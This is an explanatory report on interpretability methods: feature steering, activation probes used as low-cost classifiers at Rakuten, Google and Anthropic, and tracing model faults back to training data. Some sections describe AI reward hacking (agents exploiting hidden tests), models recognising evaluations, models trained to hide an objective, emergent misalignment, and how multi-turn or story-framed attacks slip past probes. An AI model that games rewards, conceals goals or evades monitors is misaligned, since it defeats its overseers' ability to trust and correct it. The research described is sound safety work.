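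In the appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) show a model's answer deteriorating as they turn up a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness". They asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse. At strength 0, it offered completions with both "he" and "she". At 5, it wrote "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and began discussing elementary-school teachers. If these strengths use the same scale as the earlier paper, Golden Gate Claude's feature, set to ten times its maximum, would have been well outside the safe range.

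Even inside the range, a feature's label did not reliably predict its effect. Raising "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A buyer going by the label would probably have expected gender bias to fall. A label summarises the texts that activate a feature, and Anthropic points out that there is no inherent reason for the feature's effect on the output to match the label. In another test, a feature for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed it by 3.9%.

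In one encouraging result, setting a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. But the overall bias score fell by only about 3%, and the test covered 29 features out of millions, using multiple-choice questions with ten sampled answers each.

Prompting has side effects too. When Durmus and colleagues told the model to hold various views on abortion, its share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%. Stronger prompts did not always have stronger effects either, since a persona "generally" opposed to abortion gave more anti-abortion answers (83%) than a "strongly" opposed one (68%). The comparison was small, and they conclude that neither method is clearly better. This result is more favourable to steering than AxBench's, but it comes from multiple-choice tests of opinions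 and is little evidence about written replies.

### Better labels and curved concepts

In 2026 experiments, Jørgensen and Hansen improved SAE steering by labelling features with forum tags, which supports the complaint about labels. Their method discarded rare tags and features with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. Dropping the filter for effect on the output made only a modest difference, so a good label seems to account for much of the gain. But the method selects concepts for which the SAE has a good feature, and the behaviour a customer wants may not be among the 50. The simpler labels also improved prompting.

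Steering might also improve if it followed the shape of a concept's representation. The formulas so far all move activations in a straight line, but some language models represent the days of the week roughly as points around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the circle. With seven evenly spaced days, its midpoint is only 22% as far from the centre as any day, so the later layers receive activations unlike those they normally process. Goodfire studied this problem in its 2026 work on curved concept representations. Following the curve should make intermediate settings more meaningful and do less damage, at least for concepts that have an order or a cycle. The benefit for a request such as "be funny" is less obvious, and the method would still have to work better than a prompt.

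### When steering might be worth buying

Prompting is hard to beat partly because models are trained to follow instructions. A prompt also lets the model determine where a joke or a mention of a bridge fits, while a clamped feature pushes in the same direction on every token. Anyone in the company can read and edit prompts, and they work on closed models. A feature edit works only on the model, and usually only the layer, for which someone has trained an SAE, so a customer who changes models has to start again. Jørgensen and Hansen, who set out to defend SAEs, call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production for that reason.

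Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho (2024), argued in *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering* that developers soon reach the limit of what prompts can do, and that each revision tends to break something that worked before. Steering would then produce behaviour that no prompt produces reliably, though Goodfire did not claim that it would replace prompts. The best example comes from safety research, where Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. An instruction would be unlikely to achieve this, since telling a model that it isn't being tested may make it more likely to suspect a test. But Anthropic was steering its own model and did not need an outside vendor.

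Steering also lets users adjust a trait on a continuous scale. Contrary Research gives the example of a model that is "70% friendly, 50% concise, and 80% professional". This would be useful in principle, because a prompt that asks for 70% friendliness has no agreed meaning, but someone would still have to measure what a feature strength of 0.7 does. In AxBench, stronger steering in the earlier layers first increased the presence of a concept and then reduced it. A business would have to calibrate the strength of each feature, and it could spend the same effort testing several prompts.

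The most commercially plausible advantage of steering over a system prompt is that it is harder for users to override. Users can write text that argues with a system prompt, but they can't type over an edit to the model's activations. Goodfire demonstrated this with a variant of Llama that turned up a refusal feature whenever it detected the pattern of a jailbreak. The company tested it on StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreak prompts, and claimed a drastic increase in robustness with no effect on performance, latency or cost. No outside group has confirmed that claim, and attackers can look for prompts that avoid the detector. The design also reduces the need for steering, because an operator who has detected a jailbreak can send back a fixed refusal, which leaves most of the value in the detector. Rakuten, the first customer Goodfire named, later used the company's methods in production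 to detect personal information.

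## Probes as low-cost classifiers in production

Unlike steering, a probe doesn't change what the model writes. Companies use probes mainly because they cost less than the usual alternative, which is paying for a second language model to read every message. Rakuten uses probes to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. Google and Anthropic use them to catch people misusing their models.

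### Why a probe is cheap

In a model with 4,096 activations per token, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 8,000 operations per token. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads, so a judge with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, about two million times as many as the probe.

McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, report a saving in computation of the same order. Their probes detect conversations whose text suggests that someone could come to significant harm. They trained the probes on synthetic text, tested them on varied real text and got a mean AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing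 and 1 is perfect. Medium-sized language models did about as well but used roughly a million times as much computation.

These figures leave out the cost of producing the activations, because the model has already computed them while answering the user. An operator who can't reach that model's activations has to run another model, called a sidecar, to get some. The saving then looks quite different:

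| What the operator runs | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on a model that is already running | about 8,000 |
| SAE encoder with 32,768 features | about 270 million |
| Sidecar or judge with 8 billion parameters | about 16 billion |

When a probe uses a sidecar, nearly all the cost comes from running the sidecar. This can still be much cheaper than using a large judge, but a judge the same size as the sidecar costs about as much, apart from the added cost of processing its instructions and generating its answer.

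Probes also require engineering work that the table omits, because standard software for serving language models is built to return text. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company had to extend SGLang, a widely used serving program, to copy activations off the processor and save them. A developer with its own serving system has to do similar work once, and can then add more probes with little extra work.

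### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its agents before passing the messages on. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, one aim was to keep this data from reaching external model providers. A probe on a provider's model could not do this, because the provider would already have the data, so Rakuten needed a sidecar or some other separate classifier.

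Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the design, which uses Llama 3.1 8B as the sidecar. The software splits each message into pieces of up to 128 tokens, runs the sidecar on each piece and collects the activations at layer 12. An SAE converts these into strengths for 32,768 features, and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) uses those strengths to label each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none.

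Goodfire could not train on real customers' data and had no access to Rakuten's production messages, so it trained all the detectors on synthetic examples written by a language model. The test on real English and Japanese messages was hard because they differed from the training examples in format, length and mix of personal data. The main measure was recall, the share of personal data items that a detector finds, because Rakuten cared most about not letting personal data through.

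On real messages, the SAE probe had better recall than every probe that read the activations directly, and its accuracy dropped less between synthetic and real text. It also cost less than language-model judges of comparable accuracy, from 10 times less than GPT-5 Mini to 500 times less than Claude Opus 4.1. (Goodfire's customer story gives the range as 15 to 500.) These savings come from using a small model, so a probe without an SAE would have had them too.

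Goodfire also prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data. Prompting gave an F1 score of 51%, against 96% for the probe. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct. The gap shows that the activations held information that prompting did not bring out. But the probe had a considerable advantage, because it had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had not.

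Rakuten put the SAE probe into production, and Goodfire calls it the first known enterprise use of SAEs for language-model guardrails. The customer story's figure of 44 million is Rakuten's monthly active users in Japan across all its services, probably many more people than use its agents. All the accuracy figures come from Goodfire and Rakuten, and nobody else can repeat the test on real messages because the data is private.

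### Small dedicated models

The fairest comparison in the Rakuten study was with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model built to classify text rather than write it. Goodfire fine-tuned it on the same synthetic data. DeBERTa had the same recall as the SAE probe on real messages when a detector had to mark exactly the right tokens, and it did better when marking half of an item was enough. These results are hard to reconcile with the customer story's claim of "best-in-class recall".

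Goodfire accepts that some customers should fine-tune a small model, but argues that probes are easier to extend. An operator who wants a fine-tuned guardrail to detect something new must either retrain it, which may make it worse at its old task, or run another model beside it. Adding a probe to an existing sidecar takes little training and leaves the other probes unchanged.

The case for a sidecar depends on how many things the operator wants to detect. A hypothetical dedicated classifier with 400 million parameters needs about 0.8 billion operations per token, and an 8-billion-parameter sidecar needs about twenty times as many. Rakuten looked for four kinds of personal data, and one fine-tuned model detected all four. A company with dozens of separate compliance rules would have a better reason to use a sidecar.

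However, small models don't always outperform probes. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma3-1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, to recognise high-stakes conversations, and it did worse than their probe. Personal data is also unusually easy for a small classifier to detect, since an email address looks much the same in any message. Recognising that a long conversation is leading up to a cyberattack requires more knowledge, and a probe can use what a large model has already learned.

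A dedicated classifier also has the practical advantage that it reads text, so it works with a closed model and keeps working when the operator switches models. A probe, like a feature edit, works only with the model it was built for.

### SAE features or raw activations

The Rakuten result goes against most earlier comparisons. The Google DeepMind team's linear probes had beaten its SAE probes at recognising harmful intent in new jailbreaks. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but found no way of adding them to ordinary methods that consistently improved results.

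Goodfire was surprised by its result and offers several possible reasons. The move from synthetic to real messages may have been a larger change than earlier studies tested. Its SAE had eight features per activation, while most earlier work used 32, and a larger dictionary may split concepts so finely that a probe trained on little data generalises badly. The task was to label single tokens, whereas the earlier studies classified whole prompts. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

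There is some direct evidence for the last reason. On synthetic data in English alone, the SAE probe did not beat the probe on raw activations, although the team used different SAEs for different languages, which makes the comparison less reliable. The SAE probe also did better in Goodfire's tests with deliberately wrong training labels. So an SAE may help when the training data is poor or the model handles the language badly. A buyer who wants an English classifier and has good labels has little reason to pay for one.

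### Google's probes for Gemini

Unlike Rakuten, Google has access to the activations of the model it wants to monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results informed the probes Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. Checking every conversation with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service, whereas the team's probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers.

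Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to classify because they look so much like legitimate ones. A student may ask how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and a programmer may ask for code to be checked for security holes. The team tested its classifiers on harmless prompts of this kind as well as on ordinary traffic and real attacks. It combined the results into one score, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question counted less than a missed attack.

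The hardest test used very long prompts. The team surrounded a short request with code until the harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The team trained the probes only on short prompts, except in one comparison.

| Classifier | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
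| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Probe the team selected | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |

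The ordinary linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks because it averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose it gives each of 100 attack tokens a score of 5 and each harmless token a score of −1, and flags a prompt when the average is above zero. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is (500 − 100)/200 = 2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the attack. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the many harmless tokens still outweighed the attack tokens.

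An obvious remedy is to use the highest score anywhere in the prompt. The moving-average probe does roughly this. It starts from zero and updates a running score at each token:

mⱼ = 0.5 × sⱼ + 0.5 × mⱼ₋₁

Here sⱼ is the probe's score for token j, and the final score is the largest mⱼ. This method caught 98% of the long attacks, but a 900,000-token prompt has 900,000 chances of producing a high score by accident. The probe flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts and 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

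Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that is a compromise. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average within each window and keeps the highest result. A short attack can fill a whole window even in a long prompt, while a single odd token has less influence. An alternative was to train an attention probe directly on long prompts, which lowered its weighted error to 2.38% but made training cost 22 times as much. Storage is a large part of the problem. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, saving one layer's activations for a single million-token prompt takes about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

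Goodfire notes that probes can have trouble generalising unless something controls for text length. Rakuten's system avoids this problem by splitting messages into short pieces. Short pieces are fine for finding a phone number but would be of little use against an attack spread over a conversation.

Even the selected probe missed 26% of attacks in conversations over several turns, about twice as many as Flash. When the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack as part of a story, the probe missed 42%, against 21% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. In their results, Flash and Pro do slightly better than one probe that they say outperforms every language model they tested. "Comparable", which they use elsewhere, is a better description, especially as the error bars are wide.

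### False alarms and the second stage

A detector that looks accurate in a test can be almost useless by itself when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 93% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 5.5% of good ones, and one session in 10,000 is bad. A million sessions then include 100 bad ones and 999,900 good ones:

- true alarms: 0.93 × 100 = 93
- false alarms: 0.055 × 999,900 ≈ 55,000

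About one alarm in 600 is real. If the operator blocks every flagged session, it turns away about 55,000 innocent users to stop 93 bad ones. Having a person review each alarm for one minute would take over 900 hours.

The usual solution is a cascade, in which a probe screens every session and a language model checks only those the probe flags. If the language model confirms 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, the operator is left with about 88 true alarms and 1,100 false ones. The language model reads about 5.5% of the sessions, so the second stage costs roughly an eighteenth as much as running the model on all of them.

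When a language model checks whatever a probe flags, a buyer should want a probe that misses few attacks, even if it raises more false alarms. A false alarm only makes the language model read one more item, which is tolerable, but an attack the probe misses never reaches the model. A vendor's detection and false-alarm rates are therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know whether they describe the probe alone or the whole system.

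Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system classifies a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. Only prompts in between go to the language model. A cascade with Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash reduced the error further, but the confidence intervals of most of these settings overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

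Even the second stage has limits when attacks are this rare. On short prompts, the selected probe wrongly flags 0.7% of ordinary requests, or about 7,000 in a million, and Flash wrongly flags 0.3%, or about 3,000. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only about 21 harmless prompts in a million. In practice, when one flags a harmless prompt, the other is likely to flag it too, so the real number would be higher.

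McKenzie and colleagues have evidence that probes and language models make somewhat different errors. They ran a language model on the conversations with the least certain probe scores and averaged the two scores. According to a summary of *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the combination beat either method alone at every computing budget they tried. Adding the fine-tuned Gemma3-1B also improved the results, although it was a worse detector than the probe.

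Anthropic's system has much the same design as Google's. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, both run a probe first and use a language model for suspicious cases. Anthropic's probes read every layer of the model, while Google's read one in the middle. Anthropic also classifies the user's message together with the model's reply, which can reveal an attack that looked innocent in the message alone. Its safeguards cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and did well against people hired or invited to break them. According to the digest, Google's subject is more difficult, so Anthropic's better result doesn't necessarily mean its probes are better. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that Anthropic uses its probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user.

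Google and Anthropic built these probes themselves for internal use on their own models, and neither had to buy anything from an interpretability company.

### Monitoring agents for reward hacking

The probes described so far are meant to detect misuse by people. Goodfire has applied the same technique to misbehaviour by models, in particular reward hacking, where a model scores well on a training or test objective in a way the objective's designers did not intend. For example, an agent asked to write a program might find the hidden tests and write code that passes only those.

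Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common tests for agents. These rates depend on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently, recognising an evaluation, and reasoning about hidden tests. Many developers would consider the last two warning signs but not cheating.

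The team found the signal by taking the difference between the average activations on simple code examples with and without the behaviour. It then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that most strongly activated the resulting direction. One described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described a program that turned aerial photographs into maps and hid information in the maps that it would need later. Neither passage resembles the original code examples, which is reasonable evidence that the direction represents something more general than a coding habit.

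Goodfire claims that its probes catch cases missed by language models reading the agents' written reasoning, and that they work well outside their training data. Both claims are important if they hold up, because an agent's written reasoning can omit incriminating thoughts. But Goodfire sells monitoring, and outside researchers have had little time to check its claims.

A developer monitoring its own training runs is well placed to use probes. It has access to the activations, and there is too much text for people to read and having language models read it would be very expensive. Goodfire mentions that Anthropic's investigation of recent security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A false-positive rate of 5.5% on that many transcripts would produce about 26 million false alarms.

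False alarms matter much less where the behaviour is common. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, a probe with the same 93% detection rate and 5.5% false-alarm rate will be correct in about 94% of the runs it flags. The developer can also act on patterns across runs without deciding whether each alarm is correct. If runs on one task keep setting off the probe, the task is probably broken or impossible, and the developer can fix it before training continues. Goodfire has since used probe signals as rewards during training.

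### Whether a probe involves understanding

The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* introduces linear probes as "the dumbest possible technique". Training one requires labelled examples but no knowledge of how the model recognises a phone number or a cyberattack.

Kramár and colleagues at Google gave a basic attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and one from the end of the search performed as well as the probe the researchers had designed by hand. The researchers still had to build the tests and stop the system from exploiting faults in them, but this is ordinary machine-learning work and requires no theory of how Gemini works internally.

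A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it, as Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a set of course notes from a university research group, points out. *Probing is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example from work by Nguyen and colleagues on models that recognise when someone is testing them. A probe detected this recognition with an AUROC of about 0.83, but steering along the same direction recovered less than 5% of the associated behaviour, which suggests that the direction did little to cause it.

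Rakuten can use a probe to detect phone numbers whether or not Llama itself uses that information, because the company can check the probe's answers against the text. The same is true of most requests for help with a cyberattack. In these cases the customer wants a classifier, and the model is only a convenient source of well-processed information about the text.

Goodfire says that a model "knows" it is cheating, which is a stronger claim than that a probe can distinguish cheating runs from honest ones. A direction that responds to passages about cheating might also respond when an honest agent reads about cheating, or when it considers a shortcut and rejects it. McKenzie and colleagues saw a simple version of this problem. Their probe classed the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency", while jokes about serious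 subjects lowered its score.

Interpretability could help find such mistakes before customers do by showing which concepts a probe depends on. This is the best remaining argument for building probes on SAE features, which have human-readable labels. Goodfire reports that the features behind Rakuten's probe were very interpretable, but it published the accuracy results without an analysis of those features.

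## Finding faults in training data and models

A monitor can reveal that a model misbehaves. The model's developer must then find which training examples caused the behaviour, and correct it without making the model worse at something else.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses in photographs. The researchers used a method that works backwards from the classifier's answer to score how much each pixel contributed to it. In many horse pictures, the pixels that contributed most formed a photographer's watermark in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this watermark. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier answered "horse". Measuring the classifier's accuracy did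 not reveal the fault because the test pictures came from the same collection.

Once the team had found the watermark, the obvious repair was to remove it from the pictures and retrain the model. Faults in a language model are harder to find and repair because their source may be a loose pattern spread over thousands of training documents.

### How preference data teaches unintended habits

Goodfire's most detailed debugging work uses data and models from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), a non-profit that publishes its OLMo language models together with their training data, intermediate versions and training recipes. After a model has learned to predict text, Ai2 trains it to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training comes next. Ai2's preference dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 prompts, each with a chosen response and a rejected one. A method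 called direct preference optimisation (DPO) then minimises this loss over the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the probability that the model gave it before DPO. The constant β controls how closely training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

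The DPO formula has no term for why one response was better, so if the chosen responses happen to contain more tables, flattery or invented links, DPO makes those more likely too.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict these effects before running DPO. The Goodfire team put Meta's Llama 3.1 8B through SFT on Ai2's data and trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 24 of the result. Their main method then has five steps:

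1. Run the model over every preference pair and record which features are active in each response.
2. Group the features that tend to be active together, because an SAE often splits one concept among several features.
3. Group the pairs by the concepts in their responses, ignoring which response contains them.
4. In each group of pairs, measure how much more often a concept appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and subtract the same measure for the rest of the dataset.
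5. Repeat the calculation on two halves of the data and keep the results whose sign agrees.

Suppose one group of preference pairs contains harmful requests presented as fiction. A refusal feature appears only in the chosen response in 10% of these pairs and only in the rejected response in 60%, so the group's score is 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50. If the rest of the dataset scores +0.10, the difference is −0.60, and the method predicts that DPO will make the model refuse fewer such requests. Subtracting the rest of the dataset's score matters because chosen responses may be longer and so activate more features of every kind.

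Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and compared the features in the model's answers before and after. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9). A version of the method that starts from particular kinds of prompt did worse (R² = 0.58). Many of its groups contained only about 260 pairs (about 0.1% of the data), which is often too few to change the model noticeably.

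An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was narrow. It covered one 8-billion-parameter model, its prompts came from Dolci itself, and the same SAE supplied both the predictions and the measurements. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says in *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the company has since replicated the work on models as large as Kimi K3, but this is a vendor's claim about its own work.

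Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* argues that a language model reading a dataset would have to guess what another model will learn from it, whereas features allow direct measurement. This is plausible, but the main experiments don't give a language model the same prediction task, so a buyer can't tell how much of the result a simpler method would have matched.

The method's discoveries are better evidence that it is useful. Goodfire expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic, but general tests showed almost no change. The method revealed that flattery had increased in one situation, when users sent profound-sounding nonsense about physics. Another group of pairs rewarded the model for writing stories in which characters in a pond kill the fish with their flatulence, which no developer would think to test for. Goodfire has put the groups online in a viewer, so outsiders can read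 the pairs behind each claim.

The same kind of search works on data without chosen and rejected responses. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search of 10,000 examples from Ai2's older Tulu 3 dataset for features in prompts that occurred with unexpected features in responses. Features for mathematics in the prompts appeared with features for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to mathematics problems included the words "I hope it is correct". Counting repeated phrases would probably have found this too, but it would not find a habit that is worded differently each time.

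### From a harmful answer to the examples behind it

Developers often start with a known fault instead. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri investigated one in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model. After SFT, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

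To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri represented the change in behaviour and each training pair in the same form:

b = average of (h̄(answer after DPO) − h̄(answer before DPO))

d = h̄(chosen response) − h̄(rejected response)

similarity = (b·d) / (‖b‖‖d‖)

Here h̄ is the list of activations averaged over a whole response, always taken from the model before DPO. The similarity runs from −1 to 1. In a toy model with b = (3, 4), a pair with d = (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 and probably teaches the fault. A pair with d = (−3, −4) has a similarity of −1 and should teach the opposite.

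The top real pairs scored about 0.59. In each, the chosen response complied with an explicit or offensive request and the rejected one refused. Some of these requests are matters of taste, such as one for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which many developers would allow. The team then changed the dataset of 378,000 pairs in three ways and reran DPO each time.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Reported side effects |
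|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | None on tests of mathematics, instruction-following and excessive refusal |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% | A small drop in mathematics |
| Remove the data that came from 4 of the 20 models used to write it | 84% | No drop in mathematics |

Removing pairs chosen by a language-model judge, or by a method that estimates each pair's influence from gradients, reduced the fault less at this scale. Both methods gave the larger reductions when the team removed the fewest pairs. The judge also had a cruder task, because it compared the toxicity of the two responses instead of looking for this particular fault.

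Ranking the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. According to the study's appendix, the team generated 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 responses to each, with and without the formatting instruction, from both versions of the model. GPT-5-mini therefore had 3.2 million responses to grade, while the judge had only about 756,000 to read in the whole dataset. The final probe used only 150 prompts, so a cheaper procedure may well exist. But the published figures don't show that a developer with a single fault to trace would save money.

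### Correcting a fault without causing others

Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways to stop direct preference optimization (DPO) from teaching a model an unwanted concept. A developer can remove the examples or words that carry the concept, or adjust the reward using an internal score for it. The developer can also steer the model towards the concept during training, so that it has less to learn from the examples. Inoculation prompting works similarly, except that the developer asks for the concept in the training prompts and drops the request afterwards.

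The team first tested the methods on faults it had planted. After it altered the responses to 5% of the training prompts, the model mentioned goblins in half its answers on one set of tests, and the corrections substantially reduced that share. The team had built its goblin detector from examples written for the purpose, so the experiment tested the repair but not the search for an unknown fault.

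Natural faults were harder to isolate. When the team tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model also used fewer tables, emojis and dashes. A linear probe trained to detect bold text had apparently learned to detect heavy formatting in general. Using SAE features affected the other kinds less but also removed less formatting overall, probably because an SAE splits style into narrow parts.

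The safety results covered four Llama and OLMo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. DPO made them more likely to comply with harmful requests, but it also made them less likely to refuse harmless ones, a change most users would welcome. A good correction has to make the models refuse harmful requests again without making them refuse more harmless ones. Adjusting the reward was the only method that did this fairly consistently, and it kept much of the general improvement from DPO. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit.

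Four narrower faults were hard to correct: the physics flattery, the unpleasant fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and inventing links on sensitive topics. The best correction reduced all four on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant, and it was partial. The fan fiction persisted after the team filtered it out of the preference data. The data for the earlier SFT stage contained a much larger collection of similar stories.

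Ai2 (2026) stresses how much this work depended on open data. Because Ai2 publishes every stage of training, Goodfire could change one part and compare the result with the official model. A company that trains its own models has the same access, but one that fine-tunes someone else's model can usually see only its own fine-tuning examples and could not have found the fan fiction in the earlier stage.

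### An outside test of data filtering

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested the basic assumption that removing the responsible examples removes the behaviour. They used OLMo 3 7B and supervised fine-tuning data instead of preference pairs. To save computing time, they trained on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the full set, with a less computationally demanding form of fine-tuning. They chose seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the training examples with probes, a language-model judge, a gradient method and variants of Goodfire's activation method.

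Removing the top 10% of examples generally worked no better than removing 10% at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet the filtered model reassured users as often as before. Deleting every bold marker from the data didn't reduce bold text in the answers. Training on coding problems alone still produced most of the behaviours.

Their explanation is that the model had already learned a general assistant character at an earlier stage, and that almost any chat data brings it out. Balsam similarly thinks post-training mostly makes existing behaviours more likely. Goodfire uses this idea to explain why a model's features can predict what it will learn. But the idea also implies that finding the examples that bring out a habit may not be enough to remove the habit.

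Refusal was the clear exception. Filtering changed it, and adding the removed examples back restored it. This fits Goodfire's results, which were better on safeguards than on flattery. Rosser and Lee also planted a fault by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples cut this to 13.9% when they were chosen at random, 2.7% when a probe chose them, and zero when the judge did. When a reader can recognise the bad examples from their text, a language model may therefore find them better than a probe, though it costs more.

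### OpenAI's search for causes inside the model

The financial advice experiment is an example of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example begins giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. To study the cause, OpenAI researchers compared SAE features in GPT-4o before and after such training, then steered the model with the features that had changed most (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues, 2025). One, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up in the original model produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the retrained model reduced them.

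The features showed OpenAI that training on bad advice had strengthened a character the model could already imitate. The outputs alone did not show this. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore the model's normal behaviour, and a developer could have tried that without finding the feature.

A feature can become more active without causing the bad answers. In later work from 2025, OpenAI therefore estimated each feature's contribution to a particular answer. In the notation of the earlier formulas, the usual estimate is:

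aᵢ = fᵢ (g·dᵢ)

Feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ. The gradient g measures how the log-probability of the answer changes when the activations change slightly. If a feature has a strength of 0.8 and g·dᵢ is 0.5, removing it should lower the log-probability by about 0.4. Researchers can compare these estimates for a bad answer and a good one to shortlist features that may be responsible for the bad one. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so they still have to steer with each shortlisted feature to confirm its effect.

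### Blind audits

Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a fault in a model without being told what it was. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only prompt the model, and it failed.

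This result supports giving auditors more access, but it is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability tools. The three successful teams could also search the training documents, some of which described the biases, so the game doesn't separate the value of SAEs from the value of reading the data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) compares tools more directly. An AI agent used different sets of tools to investigate 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Some internal tools helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read the replies. Several tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent, which had to decide when to use them and what their results meant.

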